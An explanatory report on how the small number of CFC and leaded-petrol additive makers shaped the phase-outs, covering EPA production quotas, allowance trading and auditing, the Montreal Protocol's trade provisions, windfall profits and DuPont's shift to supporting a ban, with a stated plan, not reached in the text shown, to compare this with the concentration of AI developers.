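# How the small number of CFC and tetraethyllead makers affected the phase-outs, and whether AI offers similar leverage

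## What were CFCs and tetraethyllead, and why regulate their makers?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, man-made gases that industry once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans, plastic foams and cleaning solvents. Tetraethyllead (TEL) is a lead compound that oil refiners mixed into petrol from the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly. Both harmed people who had never bought them, because CFCs thin the ozone layer and leaded petrol put lead into air, dust and soil. Governments spent decades ending their use. One American inventor, Thomas Midgley, helped develop both, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. In both industries, a handful of chemical companies supplied a very large number of users.

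Having so few makers may have made CFCs and tetraethyllead easier to ban, but substitutes, science and treaty money also contributed to the two phase-outs. This report examines how much the small number of producers mattered. Artificial intelligence also depends on a small number of companies. A few frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and a few suppliers sell the specialised chips needed for training. The report therefore also examines whether governments have comparable leverage over AI and, if so, over which of its harms.

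### The two chemicals

CFCs came onto the market as refrigerants around 1930. They do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they made refrigeration more efficient. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle 1989) traces how their uses then multiplied. During the Second World War, researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that insecticide worked far better as a fine mist, which led to a large trade in aerosol cans. In the 1960s manufacturers began using CFC-11 to blow plastic foam and CFC-12 to fill car air conditioners. Electronics firms later began using CFC-113 as a solvent. Between 1960 and 1974 the combined output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew by an average of 8.7 per cent a year.

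CFCs are harmful because of the same stability that made them attractive. Rain and other natural processes clean many pollutants out of the lower atmosphere within about a week, but nothing there removes CFCs in any quantity, so they drift slowly up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, survives the reaction and goes on to destroy another. Since ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation before it reaches the ground, a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. Each sustained 1 per cent loss of ozone brings about 2 per cent more non-melanoma skin cancer, according to *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, a kilogram does the same damage whichever country released it.

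Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974. In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that at first required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Later amendments required a phase-out by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

A small dose of tetraethyllead (TEL) prevents petrol from "knocking", which happens when some of the fuel in a cylinder ignites at the wrong time. Knocking wastes power and can damage the engine. Lead was first added to petrol in 1922, and by the 1970s almost all the petrol in the world contained it, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

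Lead from car exhaust settled on soil and crops and got into dust and drinking water, and people breathed and swallowed it. UNEP lists heart disease, stroke and cancer among the effects, and cites studies that suggest a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points in children. It also cites an estimate that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. UNEP led the campaign against the fuel, so it is not neutral, but even a fraction of that number would be a great many deaths.

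Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986. Drivers in 117 countries could still buy it in 2002. Algeria, the last of them, stopped selling it in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

A country that bans leaded petrol reduces lead pollution at home even if its neighbours keep using it. But CFCs damage the ozone layer globally, so a country that gives them up gets little protection if everyone else keeps using them, and it may even weaken the pressure on others to stop.

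### Where along the chain a rule can bite

CFCs and TEL both changed hands several times before causing harm. Chemical plants made CFCs, distributors or importers sold them in bulk, and manufacturers or repair firms put them into machines or blocks of foam. Years later, the CFCs leaked out or escaped when someone scrapped the machine. Refineries blended TEL into petrol, filling stations sold the petrol, and motorists burned it.

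Because the same substance passes through every link in the supply chain, a government can intervene at any of them. It can cap what the plants make or control what crosses the border. It can also limit the lead in each litre of petrol that leaves a refinery, ban a product such as the CFC spray can, or require repair shops to capture the gas before they break up an old refrigerator.

The number of people a rule has to reach depends on which link in the supply chain it targets. In December 1987 the EPA published its plans for carrying out the Montreal Protocol in the Federal Register (1987), the US government's official journal. It believed that only seven firms in the United States made the CFCs and halons (bromine-based relatives of CFCs, mostly for fire extinguishers) that the treaty covered. Fewer than 20 firms or individuals had imported or exported them in bulk in 1986. The users included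 "many thousands of small firms". Households were users too, since all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers that American factories produced in 1987 used CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. For leaded petrol, the last link was every driver who bought it.

The United States had already tried regulating CFC use. In 1978 the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFC propellants in all but "essential" aerosols. That use, which had made up more than half of American CFC consumption in the early 1970s, fell by about 95 per cent. But the use of CFCs in foam, refrigeration and solvents kept growing, and by 1987 total production had passed its pre-1974 level. Production would presumably have been higher still without the ban, but the ban did not limit these other uses. Participants in a 1986 workshop on controlling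 CFCs concluded that controls on particular applications lead to inefficiency, whereas limits on quantity maintain the incentive to cut every use (UNEP 1986).

A limit on makers affects users by raising the price. The EPA doesn't have to know which of several thousand workshops could switch to soapy water, because those that can switch cheaply do so when the chemical gets expensive, and the others pay more. As the American ban approached, CFC production had fallen 62 per cent since the Protocol and the price had risen from less than $1 a pound to $20 or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*, though a federal tax accounted for part of the rise. The EPA had considered relying on a charge alone, but objected that a charge fixes the price and not the quantity, so the country would miss its treaty target if more firms than expected chose to pay.

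Regulating makers has drawbacks, and the EPA acknowledged two. When a regulator gives existing producers the right to make a shrinking quantity, the scarcity can bring them windfall profits. Some buyers also respond little to price. CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of a computer, so electronics firms could keep buying and push the price up for everyone else, even where they had cheap ways to cut their use. The agency still chose to allot quotas to past producers and importers, largely because there were so few of them, and kept rules for particular industries in reserve.

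Another limit, which the American case tends to hide, is that a short list of makers is most useful to a government that has them on its territory. A country with no CFC plant can only monitor its ports and its users. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by limiting "consumption" as well as production, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. That definition covered only the bulk chemical, so a refrigerator that crossed the border with CFC-12 already inside it did not count.

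Countries mostly regulated lead through laws about fuel. These laws apply to refineries and filling stations, and they don't require the additive's makers to cooperate. UNEP mentions resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers in its account of the campaign, so having few makers evidently doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate.

### What "concentrated" means

Producer concentration is the degree to which a few companies account for a product's total output. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. If three companies make all of a solvent, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the two smaller companies merge, it rises to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies has an HHI of 100.

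Squaring gives the large companies most of the weight, which suits economists judging whether a market is competitive. For a regulator who wants to count and cap output under a ban, it is often more useful to know how many companies make nearly all of that output. Suppose five companies hold 20 per cent each of one market, for an HHI of 2,000, while in another market one company holds 44 per cent and 56 small ones hold 1 per cent each, for an HHI of 1,992. Despite the similar scores, an inspector would have five companies to visit in the first market and 57 in the second, where the small companies together make more than half of the output.

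How concentrated the industry was also depends on how one defines the market. Nangle counted five domestic CFC producers and about ten importers in the United States, while the EPA's count of seven producers also covered halons. But Nangle also listed Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Mexico, Venezuela and Argentina among the newly industrialised economies that already made CFCs, mainly for domestic use. Each might have had one or two plants, and so a domestic HHI near the maximum, while the number of governments whose consent mattered kept growing.

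The index also does not measure how hard it is for someone new to start production, because it covers only the companies in the market this year. A ban that makes the product scarce and expensive raises the reward for setting up an unregistered plant, so a concentrated market may not stay concentrated. Whether it does depends on how much skill, capital and raw material it takes to make each product.

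### What a production ban leaves behind

A rule that shuts every plant ends the flow of new chemical. It does nothing to the stock that people already own. For CFCs that stock has a name, the bank: the gas still sitting in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and storage tanks after production stops. The bookkeeping is simple:

*bank at the end of the year = bank at the start + new chemical put into equipment and storage − losses during the year*

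Suppose the bank holds 100 tonnes when the government closes the last plant, and a tenth of what remains escapes each year. After one year 90 tonnes remain, after five years 59, and after ten years 35, so 65 tonnes have reached the air since production ended. If the chemical had gone into spray cans instead, emissions would have stopped almost as soon as production did, because people empty the cans soon after they buy them.

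How quickly a production ban cuts emissions depends on how customers use the product, and for CFCs that changed. In a table of CFC-11 sales from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, aerosols fell from 57 per cent of sales in 1976 to 29 per cent in 1987. Refrigeration and closed-cell foam (rigid foam whose bubbles trap the gas), which hold the gas for years, rose from 23 to 49 per cent. A ban in 1976 would have cut CFC-11 emissions quickly. By 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol, about half of each year's sales went into products that would release the gas slowly, and no rule on chemical plants could prevent those releases.

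The bank also belonged to the people who owned the equipment. Lieberman (2010), in *The High Cost of Cool*, a critique of the phase-out from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, put the value of American cooling equipment that ran on CFCs at over $100 billion. He had an interest in stressing the cost, but even if the figure was much lower, owners wanted to keep their machines running, and the machines needed topping up. The EPA's 1987 proposal required rights for new production but not for recycled gas, so gas that a repair shop recovered from one machine could go into another. This made the bank a source of supply as well as emissions. As the American ban approached, the Los Angeles Times reported that many users were stockpiling.

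CFCs from past releases also remain in the air. The EPA estimated in 1987 that CFC-12 lasts about 111 years in the atmosphere, so gas from a refrigerator scrapped in the 1980s will keep destroying ozone well into the second half of this century.

Petrol has hardly any bank because drivers burn it within weeks of buying it. The use of leaded petrol in cars ended worldwide in July 2021, when Algeria used up its last stocks (UNEP, 2021). Much of the lead from that petrol is still in the soil, but cars no longer add to it.

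## How few companies made CFCs, and how was their output capped and checked?

In the mid-1970s DuPont, which had sold CFCs for decades as Freon, owned more than half of America's capacity to make them and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Its American rivals were much smaller. Europe's large producers included ICI in Britain and Atochem in France.

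Scale and freight costs kept the number of makers low. CFCs were a bulk commodity, and Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont's size gave it a substantial advantage over its competitors. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) gives the price of CFCs in the 1980s as roughly $1.50 a kilogram. Shipping gas in pressurised tanks was expensive relative to that price, so companies built their plants near their big customers, and each rich region ended up with a few large plants of its own.

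But neither scale nor freight stopped anyone else from making CFCs. Seidel and colleagues describe the production process as relatively simple, so small plants could run almost anywhere. In 1986, 22 of the countries that joined the Montreal Protocol had CFC plants, 13 of them developed and nine developing. The larger plants in developed countries still accounted for roughly 95 per cent of world output, so a government that wanted to cut world production quickly had only a small number of companies to deal with. But 22 countries already knew how to make the chemicals, and the small plants had stayed small because cheap CFCs from the large ones gave them little reason to grow. During the phase-out, production shifted towards developing countries, which had later deadlines.

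### Market shares in the United States

The clearest record of American market shares is the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992), the rule that set out the later stages of the phase-out. It lists, to the kilogram, what each company made in 1986, which the EPA needed to know to set the company's quota. The table below adds up these figures for the five main CFCs, in millions of kilograms.

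| Company | CFC-11 | CFC-12 | CFC-113 | CFC-114 | CFC-115 | All five | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 33.8 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 165.6 | 50.4% |
| Allied-Signal | 23.1 | 35.7 | 21.8 | 1.5 | – | 82.1 | 25.0% |
| Elf Atochem | 21.8 | 31.1 | – | – | – | 52.9 | 16.1% |
| LaRoche | 12.9 | 15.3 | – | – | – | 28.2 | 8.6% |
| Total | 91.6 | 147.0 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 328.8 | 100% |
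| HHI | 2,760 | 3,090 | 6,050 | 6,130 | 10,000 | 3,490 | |

Across all five chemicals the HHI comes to about 3,500, above the 1,800 level at which American competition authorities then called a market highly concentrated. Concentration varied by chemical. Four companies made CFC-11 and CFC-12, the refrigerants, propellants and foaming agents that accounted for most of the tonnage. Only DuPont and Allied-Signal made CFC-113, the electronics solvent, and only DuPont made CFC-115.

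These shares are by weight. Counting each chemical by the damage it does to ozone lowers DuPont's share to about 49 per cent and the index to about 3,400, because much of DuPont's output was CFC-113, which is somewhat less destructive per kilogram.

The EPA's list has four CFC makers, while Nangle, working from the agency's 1988 analysis, counted five. The 1992 rule also names two companies, Great Lakes Chemical and ICI Americas, that made halons in 1986 but none of the five main CFCs. Adding those two to Nangle's five gives seven, the number of firms the EPA estimated in 1987. So one CFC maker seems to have disappeared between 1987 and 1992, most likely through a takeover. The rule gave allowances to companies that had produced in 1986, so a company that had closed its plant would have been entitled to its own entry. If another company had bought it, the buyer would have added its 1986 output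 to its own.

A takeover between 1986 and 1992 would make the 1992 table slightly overstate how concentrated the industry was in 1986. When two companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*. If Elf Atochem's 16 per cent had belonged to two equal companies, the 1986 index would have been about 130 points lower. If Allied-Signal's share had been split that way instead, the index would have been about 310 points lower, near 3,200.

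Importers held only a small share of the rights to supply the American market. The same rule lists everyone with such a right for the five CFCs, and the list consists of the four makers and seven other companies, among them ICI's American arm, Hoechst Celanese and National Refrigerants. Together the seven held about 4 per cent of the total, and ICI had more than half of that. The four makers therefore accounted for about 96 per cent of the CFCs that the EPA had to control.

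### Five ways to set the limit

The Montreal Protocol limited each country's production and consumption of CFCs and let its government choose how to meet the limits. Nangle describes five methods that the EPA compared on environmental protection, efficiency, fairness, ease of administration, legal certainty, incentives to innovate and ease of enforcement.

One option was for the EPA to auction as many permits as the treaty allowed to anyone who wanted them. Buyers could have traded the permits within the year. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, each bidder could have submitted a sealed price and quantity, and the EPA would have accepted the highest bids until the permits ran out. If ten permits were available and three companies bid for six at $5 each, four at $4 and five at $3, the first two companies would win. The Treasury would collect $46 if the winners paid what they bid, or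 $30 if they all paid the highest losing bid.

The EPA worried that large companies would outbid small ones and that speculators would drive up the price or hoard supplies. It thought it could ease these problems by phasing the auctions in and reserving some permits for small firms. The legal problem was harder. The Clean Air Act gave the agency power to regulate, but an auction would also raise money for the Treasury, which might make it a tax that only Congress could impose.

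The agency also looked at a "zero-revenue" auction to get around this. Each company would start with a provisional share equal to its 1986 quantity, then state how many permits it would want at each of a range of prices. The EPA would find the price at which total demand matched the limit and give each company the number it had asked for at that price. Companies that ended up with more than their provisional share would pay those that ended up with less, and the Treasury would get nothing.

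Regulatory fees raised the same legal doubt as an ordinary auction, and the EPA objected that a charge could not guarantee the quantity of CFCs. The fourth option was direct controls on users, such as banning CFC-blown packaging or making solvent users and hospital-equipment sterilisers recycle their gas. Growth in uncontrolled industries could have cancelled the savings, as it had after the aerosol ban, and only the targeted industries would have had a reason to innovate. The fifth option, combining such controls with quotas, would have been somewhat less efficient and given the agency more to administer.

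The EPA chose plain quotas in 1988. It gave them free to the five producers and about ten importers, based on their business in 1986, and let them trade the quotas. Nangle reports that the agency considered this the easiest option to enforce, with minimal administrative costs and no legal problem.

Having so few companies made the free quotas simple to hand out, since the EPA needed reliable 1986 figures from only about fifteen of them. It did not by itself settle the choice of free quotas over an auction or a fee. Either of those could also have worked through the makers, and the doubt about raising revenue would have been a reason against both, however many makers there were.

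### How an allowance worked

The EPA began by collecting those figures. In December 1987 it published a rule in the Federal Register that gave everyone who had produced, imported or exported the listed chemicals in 1986 thirty days to report the quantities. It used a rule because letters would have reached only the companies it already knew about. A company that failed to report faced a fine of up to $25,000 a day and could lose its claim to a quota. The prospect of a quota gave companies a strong reason to report but also a reason to exaggerate, so the EPA asked for production logs and customs papers as well.

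The whole treaty used 1986 as its baseline. Negotiators met in 1987 and chose a year that had already ended, so no country could raise its output during the talks to secure a larger share.

The next step was to convert kilograms into units of ozone damage. The Protocol gives each chemical a weight, with CFC-11 as the yardstick. The national total for the five CFCs is

*1.0 × CFC-11 + 1.0 × CFC-12 + 0.8 × CFC-113 + 1.0 × CFC-114 + 0.6 × CFC-115*

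with each quantity in kilograms. Nangle calls the result the "calculated level". Under the 1988 rule a company's allowances covered the group as a whole, so a producer with allowances for 100 units could make 100 kilograms of CFC-12 or 125 kilograms of CFC-113, or any mixture that came to 100. This let producers follow demand without increasing the damage. The 1992 rule was stricter, because it issued separate allowances for each chemical.

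The treaty limited both production and consumption, so producers needed two kinds of allowance. A production allowance was the right to make a unit, and a consumption allowance was the right to add a unit to the American supply. Making a kilogram of CFC-12 used up one of each, while importing a kilogram used up only a consumption allowance. Exporters needed no allowance and could claim new consumption allowances for the amount they exported.

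The EPA illustrated this with a producer that has 20 kilograms of production allowances and 15 kilograms of consumption allowances.

| Step | Production allowances left | Consumption allowances left | Total made | Remaining in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes 15 kg | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Exports 5 kg and proves it | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Makes 5 kg more | 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 |

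The producer stops at 15 kilograms because it has run out of consumption allowances, though it still has five production allowances. Exporting 5 kilograms gives it the consumption allowances to make 5 more. It then has made its full 20 kilograms, of which 15 have gone to the American market. The company has to export before it can make the last batch because the EPA feared that a company might otherwise promise exports, produce the extra gas and then sell it at home.

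An importer could do something similar. With 20 kilograms of consumption allowances, it could import 20 kilograms, repackage and export 10, and then claim allowances to import 10 more.

If exports were credited on departure, a country could load its surplus onto ships in the last week of the year and subtract it from its own total, while the importing country would not count it until the following year. To prevent this, the 1987 proposal would have granted new allowances only when a shipment reached its destination. Nangle writes that the final rule instead counted a shipment as soon as it left, and that waiting for arrival might have made it hard for companies to use all their allowances in time.

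Unused allowances expired at the end of each control period, normally a year. Companies could sell them before then, once the EPA had confirmed from its records that the seller still had them. From 1992 each sale also slightly reduced the total number of allowances, because the seller gave up the amount sold plus 1 per cent. A company that sold rights to 100,000 kilograms lost rights to 101,000.

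The EPA tightened the cap by giving each company a smaller percentage of its baseline every year. The 1992 rule set the percentage for CFCs at 80 per cent in 1992, 50 per cent in 1995, 15 per cent from 1997 and zero in 2000. For DuPont that meant about 132 million kilograms in 1992 and 25 million in 1997. The ban was then moved up to 1996, and the EPA didn't have to design a new system for it. Its notice in the Federal Register (1995) describes the same allowances and trading, which by then also included companies in other member countries.

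Ordinary users, such as firms that blew foam or serviced refrigerators, held no allowances and filed no reports on what they bought. The EPA examined how higher prices would affect smaller firms and thought that only parts of the foam industry were at risk, because CFCs made up a large share of a foam maker's costs. It later concluded that substitutes would prevent substantial long-term harm even there.

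### How the EPA checked the numbers

A cap on a few producers works only if the government can tell what they produce. In 1987 the EPA considered asking each plant for weekly records of output and sales. It preferred a stricter version, set out in the Federal Register, with daily figures for output, sales and raw materials and continuous records of reactor temperature and pressure.

The amount of raw material a plant uses limits how much CFC it can make. Plants make CFC-12 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrofluoric acid, and each kilogram of carbon tetrachloride yields at most about 0.79 kilograms of CFC-12. A plant that used 1,000 tonnes in a year therefore cannot have made more than about 790 tonnes. If its logbook showed only 500 tonnes, the company would have to explain the difference, perhaps by poor yields or other products. The EPA also wanted records of CFC-11, because a kilogram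 of carbon tetrachloride yields more of it (about 0.89 kilograms), and of HCFC-22, a related chemical that some plants made and the Protocol did not yet limit. To hide production, a company would have had to falsify its purchase records, reactor readings and sales records consistently.

To check imports and exports, the EPA planned to compare the companies' reports with customs and census records and with other governments' reports to the treaty's secretariat. If a company's records were missing, the EPA could assume that the plant had run at full capacity for the whole period, so companies gained nothing by losing them.

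The maximum penalties were severe. Each kilogram over the limit was a separate violation, with a fine of up to $25,000 a day, so a company that overproduced by two kilograms, worth about $3 at the time, could in principle owe $50,000. The EPA could also ask a court to stop production, deduct the excess from the company's future allowances or prosecute deliberate offenders. Because the limit was annual, a company might not break it until December, when there was little time left to react. The EPA kept in reserve a rolling limit, which it could check every month against the previous twelve months.

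In the final system, producers and importers kept their own records and reported every quarter instead of every month. In 1992 the EPA estimated that each quarterly round of reporting would take a producer 88 hours and an importer 60. For a producer like DuPont, which had a baseline production of 165 million kilograms, that is about two weeks of one employee's time.

The industry had already been counting its output for years. DuPont had worked through the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, to help build what Maxwell and Briscoe call a reliable reporting system for CFC production. In the mid-1980s, DuPont's scientists used the system's figures to see that growth in other uses had more than made up for the loss of the aerosol trade.

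Those statistics could show a trend, but the EPA could not use them to set quotas because they combined companies' figures and omitted most of the chemicals on the treaty's list. The small number of makers was probably part of the reason. When only two companies make CFC-113, either can work out the other's output by subtracting its own from the published total, which gives both a reason to keep their numbers out of public tables. The EPA could legally require companies to report those numbers and let them claim confidentiality, but it eventually published every company's baseline.

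### Counting between countries

National quotas were of limited use if production moved abroad, so the treaty needed its own accounts. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. When one member sells CFCs to another, the exporter subtracts the shipment and the importer adds it, so trade between members cancels out and their total consumption equals their total production.

The balance fails when a member sells to a country outside the treaty. Suppose country A makes 100 tonnes, ships 10 to a member, B, and 5 to a non-member, C. A records consumption of 85 tonnes and B records 10, which leaves 5 tonnes uncounted. From January 1993, the Protocol let members subtract only their exports to other members. A's consumption then becomes 90 tonnes, and the total is 100 again. After that date, American exporters could no longer earn new consumption allowances for shipments to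 non-members.

Each government had to report its 1986 figures within three months of joining, using best estimates if it had no exact data. Every year after that, it had to report its production, destruction, imports and exports. These self-reported figures were still useful for checking, since an American export to Japan, for example, should have matched a Japanese import from America.

The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out. Nangle writes that members had to ban imports of bulk CFCs from non-members within a year of the Protocol taking effect. Within three years they had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, with a ban on importing them to follow. They were also to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have included many electronic components. In 1990 the members added a ban on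 exporting the chemicals to non-members, according to the EPA. A country that met the treaty's limits without joining could be exempted from these measures. This suited Taiwan, which could not join because it was no longer a UN member.

The threat of losing trade affected some countries more than others. Nangle, drawing on the EPA's analysis, thought few industrialised countries could afford to stay out of the treaty, since the others would stop buying their goods. South Korea and Brazil made their own CFCs, so a ban on the bulk chemical would barely affect them, but both exported manufactured products that contained CFCs. China and India used little CFC per person and sold most of their CFC products at home, so their incentive to join depended on how much they hoped to export later. The poorest countries had no CFC plants and few exports to protect. The pressure on producers outside the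 treaty therefore came mainly through trade in finished goods.

Membership still grew quickly. The Protocol could take effect in January 1989 if at least eleven governments or regional blocs had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. A few rich countries used most of the CFCs, so a small number of governments could meet that test. By mid-1992 the treaty had 81 members, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of world consumption of CFCs and halons. Trade measures were probably only part of the reason, because rich members had agreed in 1990 to cover poorer members' extra costs of complying.

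Some of the treaty's other rules helped keep production concentrated. A developed country could exceed its production limit by 10 per cent of its 1986 output, and later by 15 per cent, to supply developing members. The EPA believed the main purpose was to discourage new plants, since developing countries would have less reason to build their own if they could buy enough CFCs from existing factories at tolerable prices. A small producing country could also close an inefficient plant and transfer its production rights to a company abroad, provided the two countries' total production stayed within their combined limits. An American maker that wanted such rights needed a signed statement from the other country's embassy promising that the country would reduce its production by the same amount.

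These provisions worked against incentives created elsewhere in the treaty. Developing members with low consumption had ten extra years to comply, and output in developing countries grew as production in rich ones fell. The treaty's fund later paid some of them to close their plants.

### Windfall profits and a tax

The drawback of free quotas was that scarcity could bring their holders windfall profits. The EPA projected in the Federal Register that, under the treaty's original 50 per cent cut, the price of CFCs would rise by between $2.21 and $5.48 a kilogram by 1994, in 1985 dollars. Producers and importers would receive a windfall of between $2.0 billion and $5.7 billion from 1989 to 2000, depending on how quickly users adopted the cheapest ways to cut back.

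The agency described these transfers as about three times the real cost of cutting CFC use, but the ratio in its own table runs from about 1.7 to 3.1 across the four scenarios. The comparison also discounts the transfers at 6 per cent a year and the costs at 2 per cent, which makes the transfers look smaller than they would at a single rate. In all four scenarios, users would pay the producers more than the cuts cost society.

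With so few producers, they might have rationed CFCs among their regular customers according to past purchases and raised prices gradually, instead of charging all that the market would bear. The EPA thought that even then the transfers would come to nearly a billion dollars or more over ten years. Low prices would also have weakened demand for substitutes. High profits from CFCs could have delayed substitutes too, since a company that earns more from its remaining CFCs may be in less of a hurry to launch a less profitable replacement.

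Congress put a federal excise tax on ozone-depleting chemicals from January 1990, which the EPA probably could not have done. The tax was meant partly to raise revenue and partly to recover some of the windfall. It began at $1.37 a pound (about $3 a kilogram) for CFC-11 and CFC-12, with lower rates for less damaging chemicals. Congress later raised it, to $5.35 a pound by 1995.

How much of the producers' windfall a tax takes depends on how tight the cap is. Suppose the price must rise by $5 a kilogram before users cut their purchases to the limit. With a $3 tax, the Treasury receives $3 on each kilogram and the producers keep the other $2. If a $2 rise would have been enough, the $3 tax alone pushes purchases below the limit, leaving the cap as a backstop. Allowances then go unused and the producers gain nothing from scarcity.

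The tax may well have caused much of the early reduction in CFC use. Its opening rate was about $2.50 a kilogram in 1985 dollars, while the EPA had expected no price rise at all in 1989 and, in its lowest-cost scenario, a rise of $2.21 by 1994. But those projections were for a 50 per cent cut, and by 1992 the country was heading for a complete ban. Near the end of the phase-out, the Los Angeles Times reported prices of $20 a pound or more, against a tax of a little over $5. The tax had clearly not captured all of the scarcity value, though some of the remainder went to dealers and stockpilers rather than the makers.

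## Why did DuPont and other CFC makers accept a ban?

In March 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, although it had spent most of the previous fourteen years arguing against controls. The Montreal Protocol had settled on a 50 per cent cut six months earlier. The EPA issued its quotas in August, and DuPont was the largest company on the list. The EPA's administrator did not call for going beyond the treaty until September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

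### From resistance to a phase-out

DuPont took an interest in what happened to CFCs in the air before anyone had linked them to ozone. In 1972 it invited other manufacturers to a meeting on the subject, and 19 companies went on to fund research through their trade association. They eventually spent at least $20 million, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), an account by people who helped run the phase-out.

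After the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in 1974, DuPont asked Congress and regulators for two or three more years to settle the science. It pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that CFC-related business was worth $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

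Other parts of the industry were cruder. Andersen and colleagues describe full-page newspaper advertisements against the science and a trade magazine that suggested the two chemists were Soviet agents. A hostile Greenpeace case study, *Du Pont*, quotes DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975. The quotation is second-hand, and it fits poorly with Maxwell and Briscoe's account of Shapiro as a lawyer who thought that fighting environmental laws outright did the industry no good.

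In 1975, before regulators acted, Johnson Wax announced that it would give up CFC propellants. Other consumer-goods companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. This left American plants with too much capacity, so inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. ICI and Atochem kept selling propellant in Europe, where governments had rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American makers lost about 20 per cent of the world market.

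In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its controls to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont helped set up a lobby of makers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure soon eased, as the new Reagan administration had little interest in more rules and estimates of ozone loss fell. The National Academy of Sciences had earlier predicted a loss of 16 per cent, but by 1983 its estimate was between 2 and 4 per cent. In 1981 chemical makers sent UNEP a paper with three statistical studies of ozone in the 1970s, none of which found a decline. DuPont's own study estimated a gain of 1.0 per cent, give or take 1.2, so the data could not rule out a small loss.

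DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). It gave up the search in 1981, as did ICI, according to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010). DuPont's chemists had identified several candidates, but these were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale.

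In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Nobody had predicted this or could yet prove that CFCs were the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reran the atmospheric models with CFC output rising, as it then was, and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. An internal assessment recommended holding CFC production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

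The Alliance came out for an international limit that September, and DuPont followed. DuPont said it still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions, but that models predicted significant ozone depletion if emissions grew to between three and five times that level, and that scientists could not say what rate of growth was safe. It therefore backed a worldwide limit, though not a ban, under the Vienna Convention, the 1985 framework agreement on the ozone layer. While governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, the EPA wanted a phase-out within ten years and DuPont preferred twenty to thirty.

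On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged DuPont to honour its old pledge. Richard Heckert, the chairman, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that NASA had assembled, reported that the ozone layer had thinned by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again to say that DuPont would work towards ending CFC production completely, but he gave no date.

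In 1989 DuPont was aiming to phase out CFCs by 2000. In January 1990 it testified that a deadline of July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to a congressional report quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry warnings. In October 1991 DuPont adopted 1996 as its own deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991).

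### Profit, law, science and technology

Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont accepted a ban mainly because it expected to make more money from substitutes. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. The industry expected the replacements to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. They were also harder to make, and each one needed hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so fewer companies could compete. DuPont could hope to earn more while selling less, provided that governments banned the cheaper CFCs.

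A rough calculation suggests that CFC makers could bring in more revenue from the new chemicals even if they sold much less. At $1.50 a kilogram, 100 kilograms of CFCs bring in $150. If customers replace only 40 of those kilograms with the new chemicals and manage without the rest, the 40 kilograms bring in $300 to $600 at 5 to 10 times the old price.

The profit is less certain than the revenue, because the new chemicals also cost more to produce. In 1987 an EPA-convened team of experts from five countries estimated that they would cost 3 to 5 times as much to produce as CFCs. Assuming the old cost was $1.50 per kilogram, the 40 kilograms would cost $180 to $300 to make. DuPont would make no profit at the lowest price and highest cost. At the highest price and lowest cost it would make $420, which is more than its entire revenue from the old product.

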